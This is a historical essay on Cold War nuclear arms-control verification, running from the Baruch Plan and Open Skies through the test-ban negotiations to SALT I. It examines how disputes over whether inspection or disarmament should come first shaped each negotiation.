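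The Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. In November, Moscow drafted instructions for its delegates on a proposed system of national quotas for atomic production. According to a summary in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the delegates were to argue that quotas were useless without a ban on the weapons. The United States had not changed its position either. In 1949, according to a United Nations record, its delegate was still objecting that the Soviets wanted to prohibit atomic weapons "without effective means of enforcing such prohibition".

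### The best case for each order

In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. The bomb was the main American deterrent to the Soviet army in Europe. If the United States had destroyed its bombs and Moscow had then kept inspectors out, Americans would have had little chance of discovering a Soviet bomb programme in such a closed country before it succeeded. Bechhoefer judged that by January 1947 the United States had demobilised so far that Soviet acceptance of the Baruch Plan would have left it "naked". If he was right, even inspection first carried a serious risk for Washington, and a ban within three months would have been much riskier.

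The Soviet Union had to consider that the American plan might stop after its first stages. By then, foreigners would have mapped its uranium and entered its plants, and might also have found military weaknesses. The Yugoslav delegate called the proposed Authority "a vast international espionage centre". Its findings would have been most dangerous in the hands of the United States, the only country with atomic bombs. Moscow would also have had to give up its early progress toward a bomb in return for an American promise to disarm that had no date. Less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested atomic weapons at Bikini, which probably made that promise less convincing.

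### Whether the order was the real obstacle

A good deal of evidence suggests that Stalin would have refused whether inspection or disarmament came first. He had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. In October 1946, the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that Moscow wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies" without outside control. Lindsay concluded that the Soviets would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped making bombs. That was one American's inference from one conversation, but it suggests that an American first move would have achieved little.

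Forty years later, Gromyko expressed a similar view. In a passage quoted in Holloway's Wilson Center article, he was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and said Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

That second remark complicates the charge of pretext. Stalin would have built a bomb whether he simply wanted one or expected the Americans to keep theirs, so the programme does not show which was true. A better test would have been whether he stopped after the Americans destroyed their stockpile, but they never did. Even if they had, he would have had a reason to continue, because they would still have known how to make more.

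The American record is only slightly less damning. Washington did propose to give up the bomb, and Wu, who was critical of how it negotiated, did not conclude that the offer was insincere. But Washington never said what conditions would trigger the disposal of its weapons. According to the Department of Energy history, American officials disagreed about the veto but did not consider concessions on the Authority or the stages. Some of them probably thought they had time to wait. American estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb ranged from 5 to 25 years after about 1945, and Moscow knew that its own programme was further along than that, so delay seemed to carry little risk for either government.

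Baruch's demand to remove the veto on punishment was a separate obstacle, and perhaps an unnecessary one in practice. No Security Council vote could have forced the Soviet Union to accept punishment without a war, and the American delegation pointed out that states could already defend themselves under Article 51 of the Charter. The United States was also not ready to give up its own veto over the use of force in general. In 1948, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said that all the great powers would vigorously oppose such a change. Bechhoefer thought that Baruch's demand gave Moscow "the wrong reason" to reject the plan, because Soviet delegates could defend the Charter instead of discussing inspection.

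The dispute over the veto was connected to the dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Someone had to certify that control was working before the Americans disarmed, and someone had to decide what to do if it later failed. Moscow expected to lose any vote on either question.

On balance, the quarrel over sequence was genuine, but settling it would not have produced a treaty. The disagreement over ownership and inspection would have remained, as Sweden's reaction in 1948 shows, and Stalin would very probably have gone on building his bomb. "Pretext" describes the Soviet position fairly well in the summer of 1946, when Gromyko had a deadline for destruction and no plan for control, but less well after June 1947. The Americans demanded inspection first out of a real military fear, and their refusal to name a date made it easy for Moscow to dismiss the whole offer.

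Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic device, and in November the General Assembly suspended the commission's work. The United States and the Soviet Union now both had bombs to give up, and inspectors would have had to search both countries for hidden ones.

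## Open Skies and the general disarmament talks, 1955 to 1964

By 1955 the Soviet Union and the United States both admitted that inspectors could not find every hidden nuclear weapon. Each now made a more modest proposal to give warning of an attack. The Soviets wanted observers to watch for armies on the move, while the Americans wanted the two countries to photograph each other's military bases from the air.

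### The Soviet plan of 10 May 1955

The Soviet plan accepted much that Moscow had resisted since 1946. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, a study for the US disarmament agency, found that the plan adopted the Western position on the size of armies, the timing of nuclear disarmament and the need for a single control body. It also dropped the old demand for a ban on the bomb without inspection. The plan proposed two stages of a year each, with a halt to nuclear tests in the first, and the closure of all foreign bases by the end of 1957.

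During the first stage, international observers would occupy fixed posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields. An army preparing to invade has to move troops and tanks through such places, so the observers could give warning, but they would see little else from their posts. The control body would gain wider powers as disarmament went on, but the Soviets argued that governments did not yet trust each other enough to open their factories. They said a treaty that claimed to check the factories anyway would "create a false sense of security".

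This was an honest account of the problem, but the plan did not solve it. Moscow conceded that states could make bombs in secret but still asked them to give up all their declared ones. The control body would have unlimited access to the "objects of control", which the plan did not list. Violations would go to the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action. Even so, the American delegate James Wadsworth said he was "gratified" that the Soviets had accepted so many Western ideas. Six days later the Western delegates suspended the talks until their leaders had met the Soviet leaders at Geneva in July.

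### What aerial photography offered each side

In his *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* on 21 July, Eisenhower (1955) proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them. He wanted both measures to start immediately, with reductions to follow once tests had proved an inspection system reliable. The proposal, soon known as Open Skies, put inspection first.

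The Americans had far more to learn from the flights than the Soviets did. They had poor maps of the Soviet interior and could only guess at the number and location of its bomber bases. Soviet officials could already read about American bases in newspapers and buy detailed maps of the United States. Flights would still have shown them whether American bombers were gathering for an attack, but the original offer covered only the two countries themselves, not American bases abroad. In October, Washington offered to extend the flights to other countries, which would have included those bases.

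Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected the idea at the buffet after the session. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded that Khrushchev thought the flights would only let each side's intelligence service confirm the fragments of information it already had. He also complained that the plan left armaments as they were and might allow them to grow. Eisenhower told the Soviet defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, that he would have paid many roubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides.

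They were both right, since a photograph of an airfield can show both that no attack is coming and where to drop the bombs. The Soviets also had to hide how few bombers they had. At an air show that same month, they had reportedly flown a few new bombers past the crowd more than once to make the force look larger.

A week after the summit, American officials discussed what they hoped to gain from the flights. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's reasoning that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was certain of escaping retaliation, and that it could not be certain without surprise. Defence Secretary Charles Wilson said that the flights would reduce fear because each side would know where the other's forces were. Khrushchev objected to the flights because they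 would reveal where Soviet forces were.

The plan also worried some Americans. Senator William Knowland imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" flights, and Dulles replied that only a few planes might be needed.

Private remarks by Eisenhower and Dulles are fairly good evidence that the Open Skies offer was serious, although Khrushchev suspected propaganda and the offer was certainly good propaganda. Eisenhower told his advisers that he had offered to accept the Soviet control posts too if Moscow accepted the flights, even though he thought the posts would need an impractical number of inspectors. Khrushchev had not replied. Dulles urged the council not to treat the plan as a stunt.

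Washington was less serious about disarmament. On 6 September its negotiator, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the summit, including those Moscow had accepted in May. To Moscow, it must have looked as though the Americans had withdrawn their proposed reductions but kept their demand for inspection. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that because the West never explored the Soviet May plan, nobody found out how much Moscow would have conceded.

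Moscow did go somewhat further on inspection. In March 1956 it proposed a plan for conventional forces alone, under which the control body would start work a month before the first reductions and could enter bases, depots and arms factories. In November it accepted aerial photography within 800 kilometres of the line between the NATO and Warsaw Pact armies. Measured from the border between the two Germanies, this zone extended beyond Paris in the west but covered very little of the Soviet Union in the east. At a conference in Geneva in late 1958, according to the NRO, the Soviets again proposed aerial reconnaissance, combined with observation posts along the East-West border. They would accept inspection to detect preparations for an invasion of Europe, but still refused to let inspectors or aircraft map the Soviet interior.

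### What the U-2 found

Eisenhower already had another way to get the photographs. In November 1954 he had approved the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly above the reach of Soviet fighters, and it first flew within weeks of the Geneva summit. From July 1956 until May 1960, American pilots and a few British ones flew it over the Soviet Union about two dozen times without permission.

The U-2 flights supported Eisenhower's argument that knowledge could calm fears. The US Air Force believed that Moscow was building long-range bombers in large numbers. In July 1956 the U-2 photographed nine bomber bases in the western Soviet Union and found none of the new bombers. Eisenhower could then resist demands for a much larger American bomber force. The flights covered too little of the country to settle a later scare about Soviet missiles. Satellites ended that scare in 1961.

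The same photographs also supported Khrushchev's objection to Open Skies. American planners used them to locate bases, factories and air defences and to choose targets. The photographs also showed that the Soviet Union was weaker than it claimed. If Moscow had accepted Open Skies, it would have traded this information for photographs of the United States, which it already knew much better than Washington knew the Soviet Union.

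Eisenhower's proposal had one advantage over spying, because both sides would have seen the pictures and known what the other had seen. The U-2 flights reassured only the president and a few officials. He would not reveal his evidence in public, so his critics kept warning that the Soviets were ahead. Soviet radar tracked the planes from the start, and Moscow saw the flights as an insult and a threat. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 with a missile and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The affair wrecked a summit in Paris that month, and in June the Soviets walked out of the ten-nation disarmament talks in Geneva.

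### Weapons destroyed and weapons kept

Those talks had followed Khrushchev's proposal of September 1959 for "general and complete disarmament", under which every state would give up all its forces except those it needed to keep order at home. The Soviet government was unusually open about its difficulty with inspection. In a passage that Coe and Vaynman quote, it called the trade-off between transparency and security a "contradiction" that would last until disarmament was complete. It proposed to increase inspection in step with disarmament.

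Khrushchev explained the reasoning to John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, on 27 July 1961. *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, the Soviet record (Usachev and Sukhodrev, 1961), quotes him as saying that inspection before disarmament would be "nothing other than intelligence". Once the Americans had seen the Soviet forces, he argued, they might revise their view of the military balance and abandon disarmament. He would accept inspectors at railway junctions, ports and airfields, but would let nobody near Soviet missiles while the United States kept bases on foreign soil. Once all armies were gone, inspectors could go anywhere, because there would be nothing left to spy on.

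McCloy and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin spent that summer drafting principles for new talks. Zorin and Stevenson (1961) sent the result, *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*, to the United Nations on 20 September. Disarmament would proceed in stages, and no stage could give any state a military advantage. A new stage would begin only after a review found that states had carried out the previous one, inspectors had verified it, and any extra inspection arrangements needed for the new stage were ready. Inspectors would have unrestricted access, not subject to veto, wherever effective verification required it.

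On paper this settled much of the argument over sequence, because each stage would contain some disarmament and some inspection. But the two governments had not agreed on what inspectors should verify. The American draft included a sentence saying that inspectors should check both that reductions took place and that the forces each state kept did not exceed the agreed levels. Zorin accepted everything in the draft except that sentence.

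McCloy and his fellow negotiator Arthur Dean advised Kennedy to drop the sentence. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, they argued that refusing the whole statement over one sentence would look like a pretext. They admitted that others might portray the agreement as "more meaningful than it actually is" and planned to protect the American position in a separate letter. McCloy wrote to Zorin that checking retained forces remained "a key element in the United States position". Zorin replied the same day with Moscow's usual objection to control over armaments.

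Both sides repeated the argument that November. The United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961) records Zorin's complaint that the first stage of the American plan would cut each superpower's forces only to 2.1 million but open all its remaining forces, atomic industry and missiles to inspection. The United States then had about 2.5 million people in uniform, so his complaint was justified at least on manpower. Adlai Stevenson, the American delegate, replied that watching a state destroy one weapon was useless if it could be building two more. Under the Soviet system, he said, states would "disarm in public while remaining perfectly free to rearm in private".

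Suppose a state declares 100 missiles, hides another 20, and has to destroy 30 in the first stage. Inspectors watch the destruction and correctly report that the state has met the requirement. They would report the same thing if it had started with exactly 100, because they see only the missiles it brings to them. The state now has 90 missiles instead of the permitted 70. By the last stage, inspectors have watched it destroy all 100 declared missiles, and it still has 20 while its honest rival has none. Under the Soviet plan, inspectors could then search the whole country, but the rival would already have disarmed.

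Counting the 70 declared missiles would not expose the 20 hidden ones either. To find those, inspectors would have to search places the state has not declared, such as forests, tunnels and army depots, and they would learn where its defences are. The American demand to check "retained forces" therefore went beyond counting declared weapons, and Moscow understood this. According to a secret paper written for the US disarmament agency in 1963, cited by Coe and Vaynman, the Soviets mainly feared that access to their territory might give the Americans new targets and make it easier to destroy Soviet forces in a first strike. The paper also described Soviet leaders as disliking any authority on their soil that they did not control.

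The small size of the Soviet arsenal made this fear more reasonable. Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy defence secretary, had correctly announced that the United States was well ahead in the means of delivering nuclear weapons, but three weeks later Zorin told the UN committee that everyone knew the Soviet Union was ahead. A country with a few dozen missiles or fewer can tolerate less exposure than one with hundreds, because a surprise attack could destroy its whole force if the attacker knew where the missiles were.

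Khrushchev also offered to accept whatever inspection the West proposed if the West accepted the Soviet programme of disarmament, and Zorin repeated this offer to the committee. The programme called for states to destroy all their missiles, bombers and other means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage. Khrushchev had told McCloy that this would deal with hidden bombs, since a bomb is of little use without something to carry it. But a state could also hide missiles, and if inspectors missed 20 of them, the United States would discover the mistake after giving up its own.

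### Inspection that grows with disarmament

Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, looked for a compromise that tied the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament. He drew a curve in which the inspection needed started low and rose as the permitted forces shrank. For example, if hidden missiles become dangerous once they reach a tenth of the permitted number, inspectors have to be able to find a stock of 100 when each side may keep 1,000 missiles, but a single one when each may keep ten.

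The curve partly satisfied both governments, since Moscow could have light inspection while it still had many secrets to protect and Washington could have thorough inspection before arsenals became dangerously small. But the Soviet Union, which had the most to fear from a search, was already on the steep part of the curve in 1961 because its arsenal was small to begin with. The curve also showed how much inspection was needed but not where inspectors should look.

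Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, had an answer to that. He proposed that states open their territory one zone at a time. The United States included a version of his idea in its draft treaty of April 1962, as one example of how verification might work. It had five steps:

1. Each state divides its territory into zones and declares how many weapons are in each, but not where they are.
2. The other side chooses a zone.
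3. The state reveals the exact location of the weapons in that zone, while inspectors watch the boundary so that nothing leaves.
4. Inspectors search the zone from the ground and the air and compare what they find with the declaration.
5. The zone stays open, and the other side later chooses another, until the whole country is open at the end of disarmament.

The state draws the zone boundaries before it knows which zone its rival will choose, so it has to make an honest declaration for every zone.

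Suppose the state with 100 declared missiles has ten zones with ten missiles in each, and inspectors search three zones in the first stage. They learn the location of 30 missiles, and the other 70 stay secret. If the state has hidden its 20 extra missiles in a single zone, the chance that inspectors search it is 30 per cent. If it has split them between two zones, the chance of searching at least one rises to 53 per cent, because only 56 of the 120 possible choices of three zones miss both. If it has spread them over five zones, only 10 choices miss them all, and the chance is about 92 per cent. One undeclared missile is enough to prove the declaration false. Inspectors can therefore have a good chance of catching widespread cheating while most of the country is still closed, though a state that hides all its extra missiles in one zone is more likely to escape detection.

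These figures assume that a search finds everything in the zone and that nothing leaves before the search begins. American officials especially doubted the second assumption. The State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group*, which examined zonal inspection for the Kennedy administration, found that watching transport would take by far the most inspectors and that guarding every zone boundary in a country was impractical. It suggested guarding only the chosen zone, stopping all traffic out of it for a few hours under air surveillance, and using the whole inspection force to seal it before the search began.

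The panel also warned that a state might gerrymander boundaries, for example by drawing one close to a secret depot so that trucks could empty it in an hour. It doubted that American intelligence could check declared missile numbers, but thought that intelligence could probably check the number of fixed launch sites. The panel therefore wanted any agreement to cover launch sites as well as missiles. It recommended field tests before anyone settled how many inspectors the system would need.

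Moscow rejected zonal inspection as another form of control over armaments. Sohn's method limited how much the Americans would see at any one time, but they would still see weapons that the Soviet Union was entitled to keep. The Americans would choose the zone, and they would probably begin with the one they most wanted to see. If it contained a large share of the Soviet missile force, or an important command centre, a single search might do most of the damage that Moscow feared. Dividing the zones by military value would have reduced this danger, but the two sides would have had to discuss what was in the zones before they could agree that they were equal.

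### Gromyko's offer to keep some missiles

Another approach was to make hidden missiles matter less. On 21 September 1962 Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, proposed to the UN General Assembly that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep a small, agreed number of intercontinental missiles and some defensive missiles until the end of the second stage of disarmament. In September 1963 he extended the period to the end of the third and last stage.

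The offer responded to a real American fear that, after complete disarmament, a cheater with hidden missiles would face a rival with none. If each side openly kept 50 missiles, a cheater hiding 20 more would have 70 against 50, and the rival could probably still retaliate. Soviet negotiators also said in 1963 that inspectors could watch the retained missiles at their launch pads, a significant change for a government that had refused for years to let anyone inspect the weapons it kept.

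Gromyko's proposal did not settle the matter, partly because he never said how many missiles would be kept. Fifty missiles might deter an attack, but five might not, especially if the other side knew where they were. The Soviets also still wanted to get down to the small number in the first stage, while the Americans wanted to cut each kind of weapon by a percentage over several years. Under Gromyko's timetable, the United States would quickly have lost its bombers, its missile submarines and the foreign bases on which its European allies relied, while large numbers of Soviet troops remained nearby.

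Inspectors at the permitted launch pads also could not look for missiles anywhere else. In the example, they would count 50 missiles and miss the 20 elsewhere. A force of 50 made missing them less dangerous, but the United States still wanted to search for undeclared weapons and the Soviet Union still refused. By 1964 the two governments were making more progress on smaller agreements that did not require a search of the Soviet interior, such as the partial test ban of 1963.

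### The Open Skies Treaty

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989. By then satellites had been photographing the United States and the Soviet Union for almost three decades, so flights would reveal far less that was still secret. Members of NATO and of the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Unlike Eisenhower's proposal, the treaty was not meant as the first step towards general disarmament, so nobody had to decide whether inspection or disarmament should come first.

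The treaty opened the whole territory of each member to unarmed observation flights, at 72 hours' notice and up to a yearly quota. It also met some of Khrushchev's objections by limiting the cameras' resolution to about 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell a tank from a truck but not to study the tank's design. The host could examine the aircraft and its sensors before the flight and put its own observers on board. Every member could obtain copies of the photographs, which benefited countries without spy satellites the most.

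The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, after accusing Russia of limiting flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory on the Baltic, and along the border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass photographs of its territory to the Americans. It did not get the guarantees it wanted, and it left in December 2021. The other members, most of them European, kept the treaty in force among themselves.

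## The test ban and arms limits checked by satellite, 1958 to 1972

A nuclear test ban seemed easier to check than disarmament because instruments in one country can detect many explosions in another. The United States and the Soviet Union still began with their usual disagreement over whether controls should come first. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, recount that Moscow at first wanted testing to stop before anyone built a control system, while Washington wanted controls before it signed. In 1957 the Soviets unexpectedly agreed to control posts on their territory before a treaty. The next summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out what such posts could detect.

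### Explosions and earthquakes

The scientists agreed that tests in the air or under water were easy to detect from sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. A deep underground test releases no debris, so only seismographs could pick it up, and seismographs also record earthquakes. In 1958 the scientists accepted the direction of the first ground movement as a way to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. But background noise often hid the first movement. Western scientists also pointed out that a country running its own stations could switch a few wires to make an upward movement look like a downward one.

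The conference recommended about 170 control posts around the world. They were supposed to identify 90 per cent of underground events as large as a five-kiloton explosion (one kiloton equals 1,000 tons of TNT). Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. Soviet scientists expected about 20 unidentified events a year, while the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* put the number at "perhaps as many as 100".

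These estimates rested on a single contained underground test. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new explosions in Nevada had made the problem look much worse. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was about zero. Burr and Montford explain in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that the Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Because the work was so secret, correcting the error took years.

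American experts also misjudged how strongly Soviet explosions would register. In February 1960 Washington proposed to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75. Its experts related the magnitude m to the explosive yield Y, in kilotons, by

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

which makes 4.75 equal to about 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the main Soviet test site gave

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

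and there the same magnitude corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons. The proposed limit would therefore have been much stricter on Moscow than either side realised. The Soviets accepted it in March 1960, on condition that smaller tests also stopped for a time, but the U-2 affair in May ended hopes of an early treaty.

Some critics of a ban worried more about deliberate evasion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A ten-kiloton test would need a cavity of about a million cubic metres. Soviet scientists accepted the theory but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. American engineers later planned a cavity for a 0.1-kiloton bomb, which they expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun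 building it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that opponents of a ban could stress the assumptions most favourable to a cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the cheating would be.

In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton device in New Mexico, and the explosion could support both sides of the argument. A speaker quoted in a United Nations record of the Geneva talks cited recordings from stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan as proof that national stations were good enough. But detecting an explosion is easier than identifying it as one. Richards and Zavales report that seismologists first placed the New Mexico explosion about 130 kilometres deep, though it was really about 350 metres down. Moscow's proposed rules for choosing which events to inspect would have classed it as an earthquake.

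### Three inspections or seven

At first the Soviets wanted a veto over each inspection. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested that the two sides instead agree on a fixed number of inspections a year, so that nobody would have to vote on them. The Americans asked for about 20. In July 1960 the Soviets offered three, and in late 1961 they withdrew the offer and insisted that each country rely on its own instruments.

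Khrushchev again offered two or three inspections in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would settle for two to four. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. No American record of the conversation exists, although the interpreter supported Dean. Khrushchev thought he had met the American terms, whereas Kennedy saw only a repeat of an old Soviet offer. In January, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin said his government had named two or three as a basis for agreement, not for bargaining, since it opposed even one inspection in principle.

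By April the United States and Britain had lowered their demand to seven inspections, and Kennedy had privately authorised a settlement at five. Daley argues that both three and seven were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical findings.

A rough calculation shows how much the extra visits would have raised the chance of inspecting the site of a secret test. American data from 1962 suggested that 10 to 15 unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 would occur in the Soviet Union each year. Suppose there are 12, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. They have a 25 per cent chance of visiting the test site with three visits and a 58 per cent chance with seven. If three of the 12 are secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one is 62 per cent with three visits and 95 per cent with seven. Weapons designers usually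 need more than one test, so three visits would have been a real deterrent, though a weaker one than seven. Spies might also have helped inspectors choose which sites to visit.

But finding the site would not have been enough. Harold Brown, a physicist who advised the American delegation, thought in 1959 that an on-site inspection had only a "very small" chance of success. Smaller tests would also have been lost among the more numerous small earthquakes.

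Khrushchev had some grounds for calling the inspectors spies. In 1959 Eisenhower and his advisers discussed the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Kennedy offered to let the Soviets take security precautions while inspectors travelled to a site, and suggested the two sides could work out some arrangement for earthquakes near sensitive bases. Khrushchev dismissed similar safeguards that Western negotiators offered in Moscow in July.

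American officials also expected a full ban to preserve their lead in weapons design, as Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy in 1962. Moscow would therefore have admitted foreigners under a treaty that prolonged its own inferiority. But it had wanted a ban since the mid-1950s, partly to keep other countries from getting the bomb, so this disadvantage was probably not decisive.

The two sides also disagreed about what to negotiate first. In a joint letter of 15 April, printed in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that they wanted to settle how inspections would work before fixing how many there would be. Khrushchev wanted the number first. Seven visits would be worth little to the West if the host could keep inspectors away from the right spot, and a delegate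 in another United Nations record argued that a smaller quota made it more important for each visit to deter cheating. If Moscow had accepted the Western sequence, it would have granted inspectors powers without knowing how often they would use them.

Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a quota of inspection visits spread over several years. *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, put the quota at 30 visits in seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev had already told the British ambassador in March that he "would add not a single one".

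A compromise at five inspections a year might not have saved the full ban. Many in Congress thought even the American terms were too weak, and a treaty needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to keep testing. At the end of May, 34 senators proposed a resolution in favour of a partial ban, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

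### The treaty of 1963

On 2 July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, and this time he did not insist that those tests be paused. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It does not mention inspectors or a control organisation.

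This was a large change for the Western governments. ADST (2016), an American oral-history organisation for diplomats, notes that these governments had feared any treaty without strict controls would set a bad precedent. They could accept this one because each side could already detect most of the tests it banned. In September 1961, for instance, American sensors had detected the first explosion of a new Soviet test series almost immediately. The treaty therefore required no new inspection system for Washington to trust or Moscow to admit.

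The drawback was that the arms race continued underground. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty only if the United States kept up a large underground testing programme, stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests and improved its ability to detect violations. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week.

The technical obstacle shrank much sooner than the political one. In the early 1960s seismologists found that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions that send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior. Comparing the two kinds of wave distinguished explosions from earthquakes far more reliably than looking at the first movement of the ground. By the late 1960s, without posts inside the Soviet Union, seismologists could monitor tests about as well as Washington had demanded in 1963.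 Governments did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996.

### Checking from orbit

By the time of the test ban, the United States could also watch Soviet missile bases without permission. In August 1960 an American plane caught a capsule of film dropped from a Corona satellite. That one mission had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union got its own photographic satellites in 1962, and in 1963 it dropped its demand that the United Nations outlaw spying from space.

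Each government could now photograph the other's missile silos and make its own baseline count before negotiations began, so the leading power got inspection first without having to ask for it. Each could also watch for new construction during the talks and, if they succeeded, keep photographing the same sites to check compliance.

The photographs also revealed targets, which was Khrushchev's objection to Open Skies. But satellites would take the photographs with or without a treaty, so signing one gave away little more. By the late 1960s, having its missiles located was also less dangerous for Moscow, because it had many more of them, with concrete silos to protect them and a growing number on submarines that satellites could not track under water.

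### The freeze proposal of 1964 and the agreements of 1972

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on the number and characteristics of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. His government wanted inspectors on Soviet territory to check it. The Soviet Union refused, although Coe and Vaynman found that at one stage it had proposed inspecting declared missiles and the factories that made them.

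American officials were not sure they could accept their own plan. One told the journalist John Newhouse that checking each other's inventories was no more acceptable to Washington than to Moscow. The US disarmament agency feared that inspectors might learn about American warheads and the devices that helped the warheads get past defences. Officials decided that opening the relevant factories was against American interests, but that without similar access to Soviet factories they could not tell whether the Soviets were complying.

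The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969 and produced two agreements, neither of which provided for inspectors. Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites (later reduced to one) for shooting down incoming missiles, with no more than 100 interceptor launchers at each. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze launchers for long-range missiles for five years.

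Coe and Vaynman attribute the different results to satellites, which gave Washington enough confidence to drop its demand for inspections. This is only part of the explanation, since American satellites had already been photographing the Soviet Union for more than three years when Johnson proposed a freeze in 1964. The pictures had improved by 1972, but the negotiators had also switched from limiting missiles, as the freeze would have done, to limiting launchers in SALT I. Satellites could reliably count silos and submarines, but not the missiles themselves, many of which might be in factories or storage.

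The balance of forces had also changed. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, so a freeze would have preserved the American lead. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based launchers, finished or under construction, against 1,054 American ones, while the United States led in bombers and in missiles with several warheads. Moscow might well have rejected the 1964 freeze even if satellites could have verified all of it.

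SALT I prohibited both countries from starting to build more fixed land-based launchers after 1 July 1972, but did not state how many either had. Each side could count the other's existing launchers from its own photographs, so Moscow did not have to hand over a list.

### The rules that protected the satellites

The two agreements contain almost identical articles on verification. They set out three rules:

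1. Each country would check compliance with the "national technical means of verification at its disposal", used in keeping with international law.
2. Neither would interfere with the other's technical means.
3. Neither would use "deliberate concealment measures" that made verification by those means harder.

The first rule gave legal standing to a kind of spying that Moscow had tried to outlaw ten years earlier. It did not mention satellites because both governments still treated them as secret. The American government did not publicly confirm that it photographed from satellites until 1978. The second rule banned a country from shooting down or blinding a satellite that was checking the agreement. Without it, a state planning to cheat could have destroyed the satellites first.

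The ban on concealment burdened the lagging power most, since it now had to leave some of its forces in view. However, neither country had to change how it already built, assembled or repaired weapons. A shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could go on doing so, but a new cover over a missile silo might be a violation.

The agreements also relied on a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where either side could raise doubts privately. The Soviets complained there about shelters that the Americans had put over silos to protect repair work from the weather. Washington denied hiding anything but eventually made the shelters smaller. A satellite could show a change like this but not the reason for it, so the governments still had to ask each other.

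Detection alone could not stop a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The monitoring had worked, since the radar was not yet operating, but the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, after six years of argument.

### What satellites could not count

A photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are on the missile inside. In 1970 the United States began to deploy Minuteman III, which could carry three warheads and aim each at a different target. SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. By 1975 the Americans had put Minuteman III in 550 silos, which could hold 1,650 warheads without breaking the limit. The Soviets followed with multiple-warhead missiles of their own.

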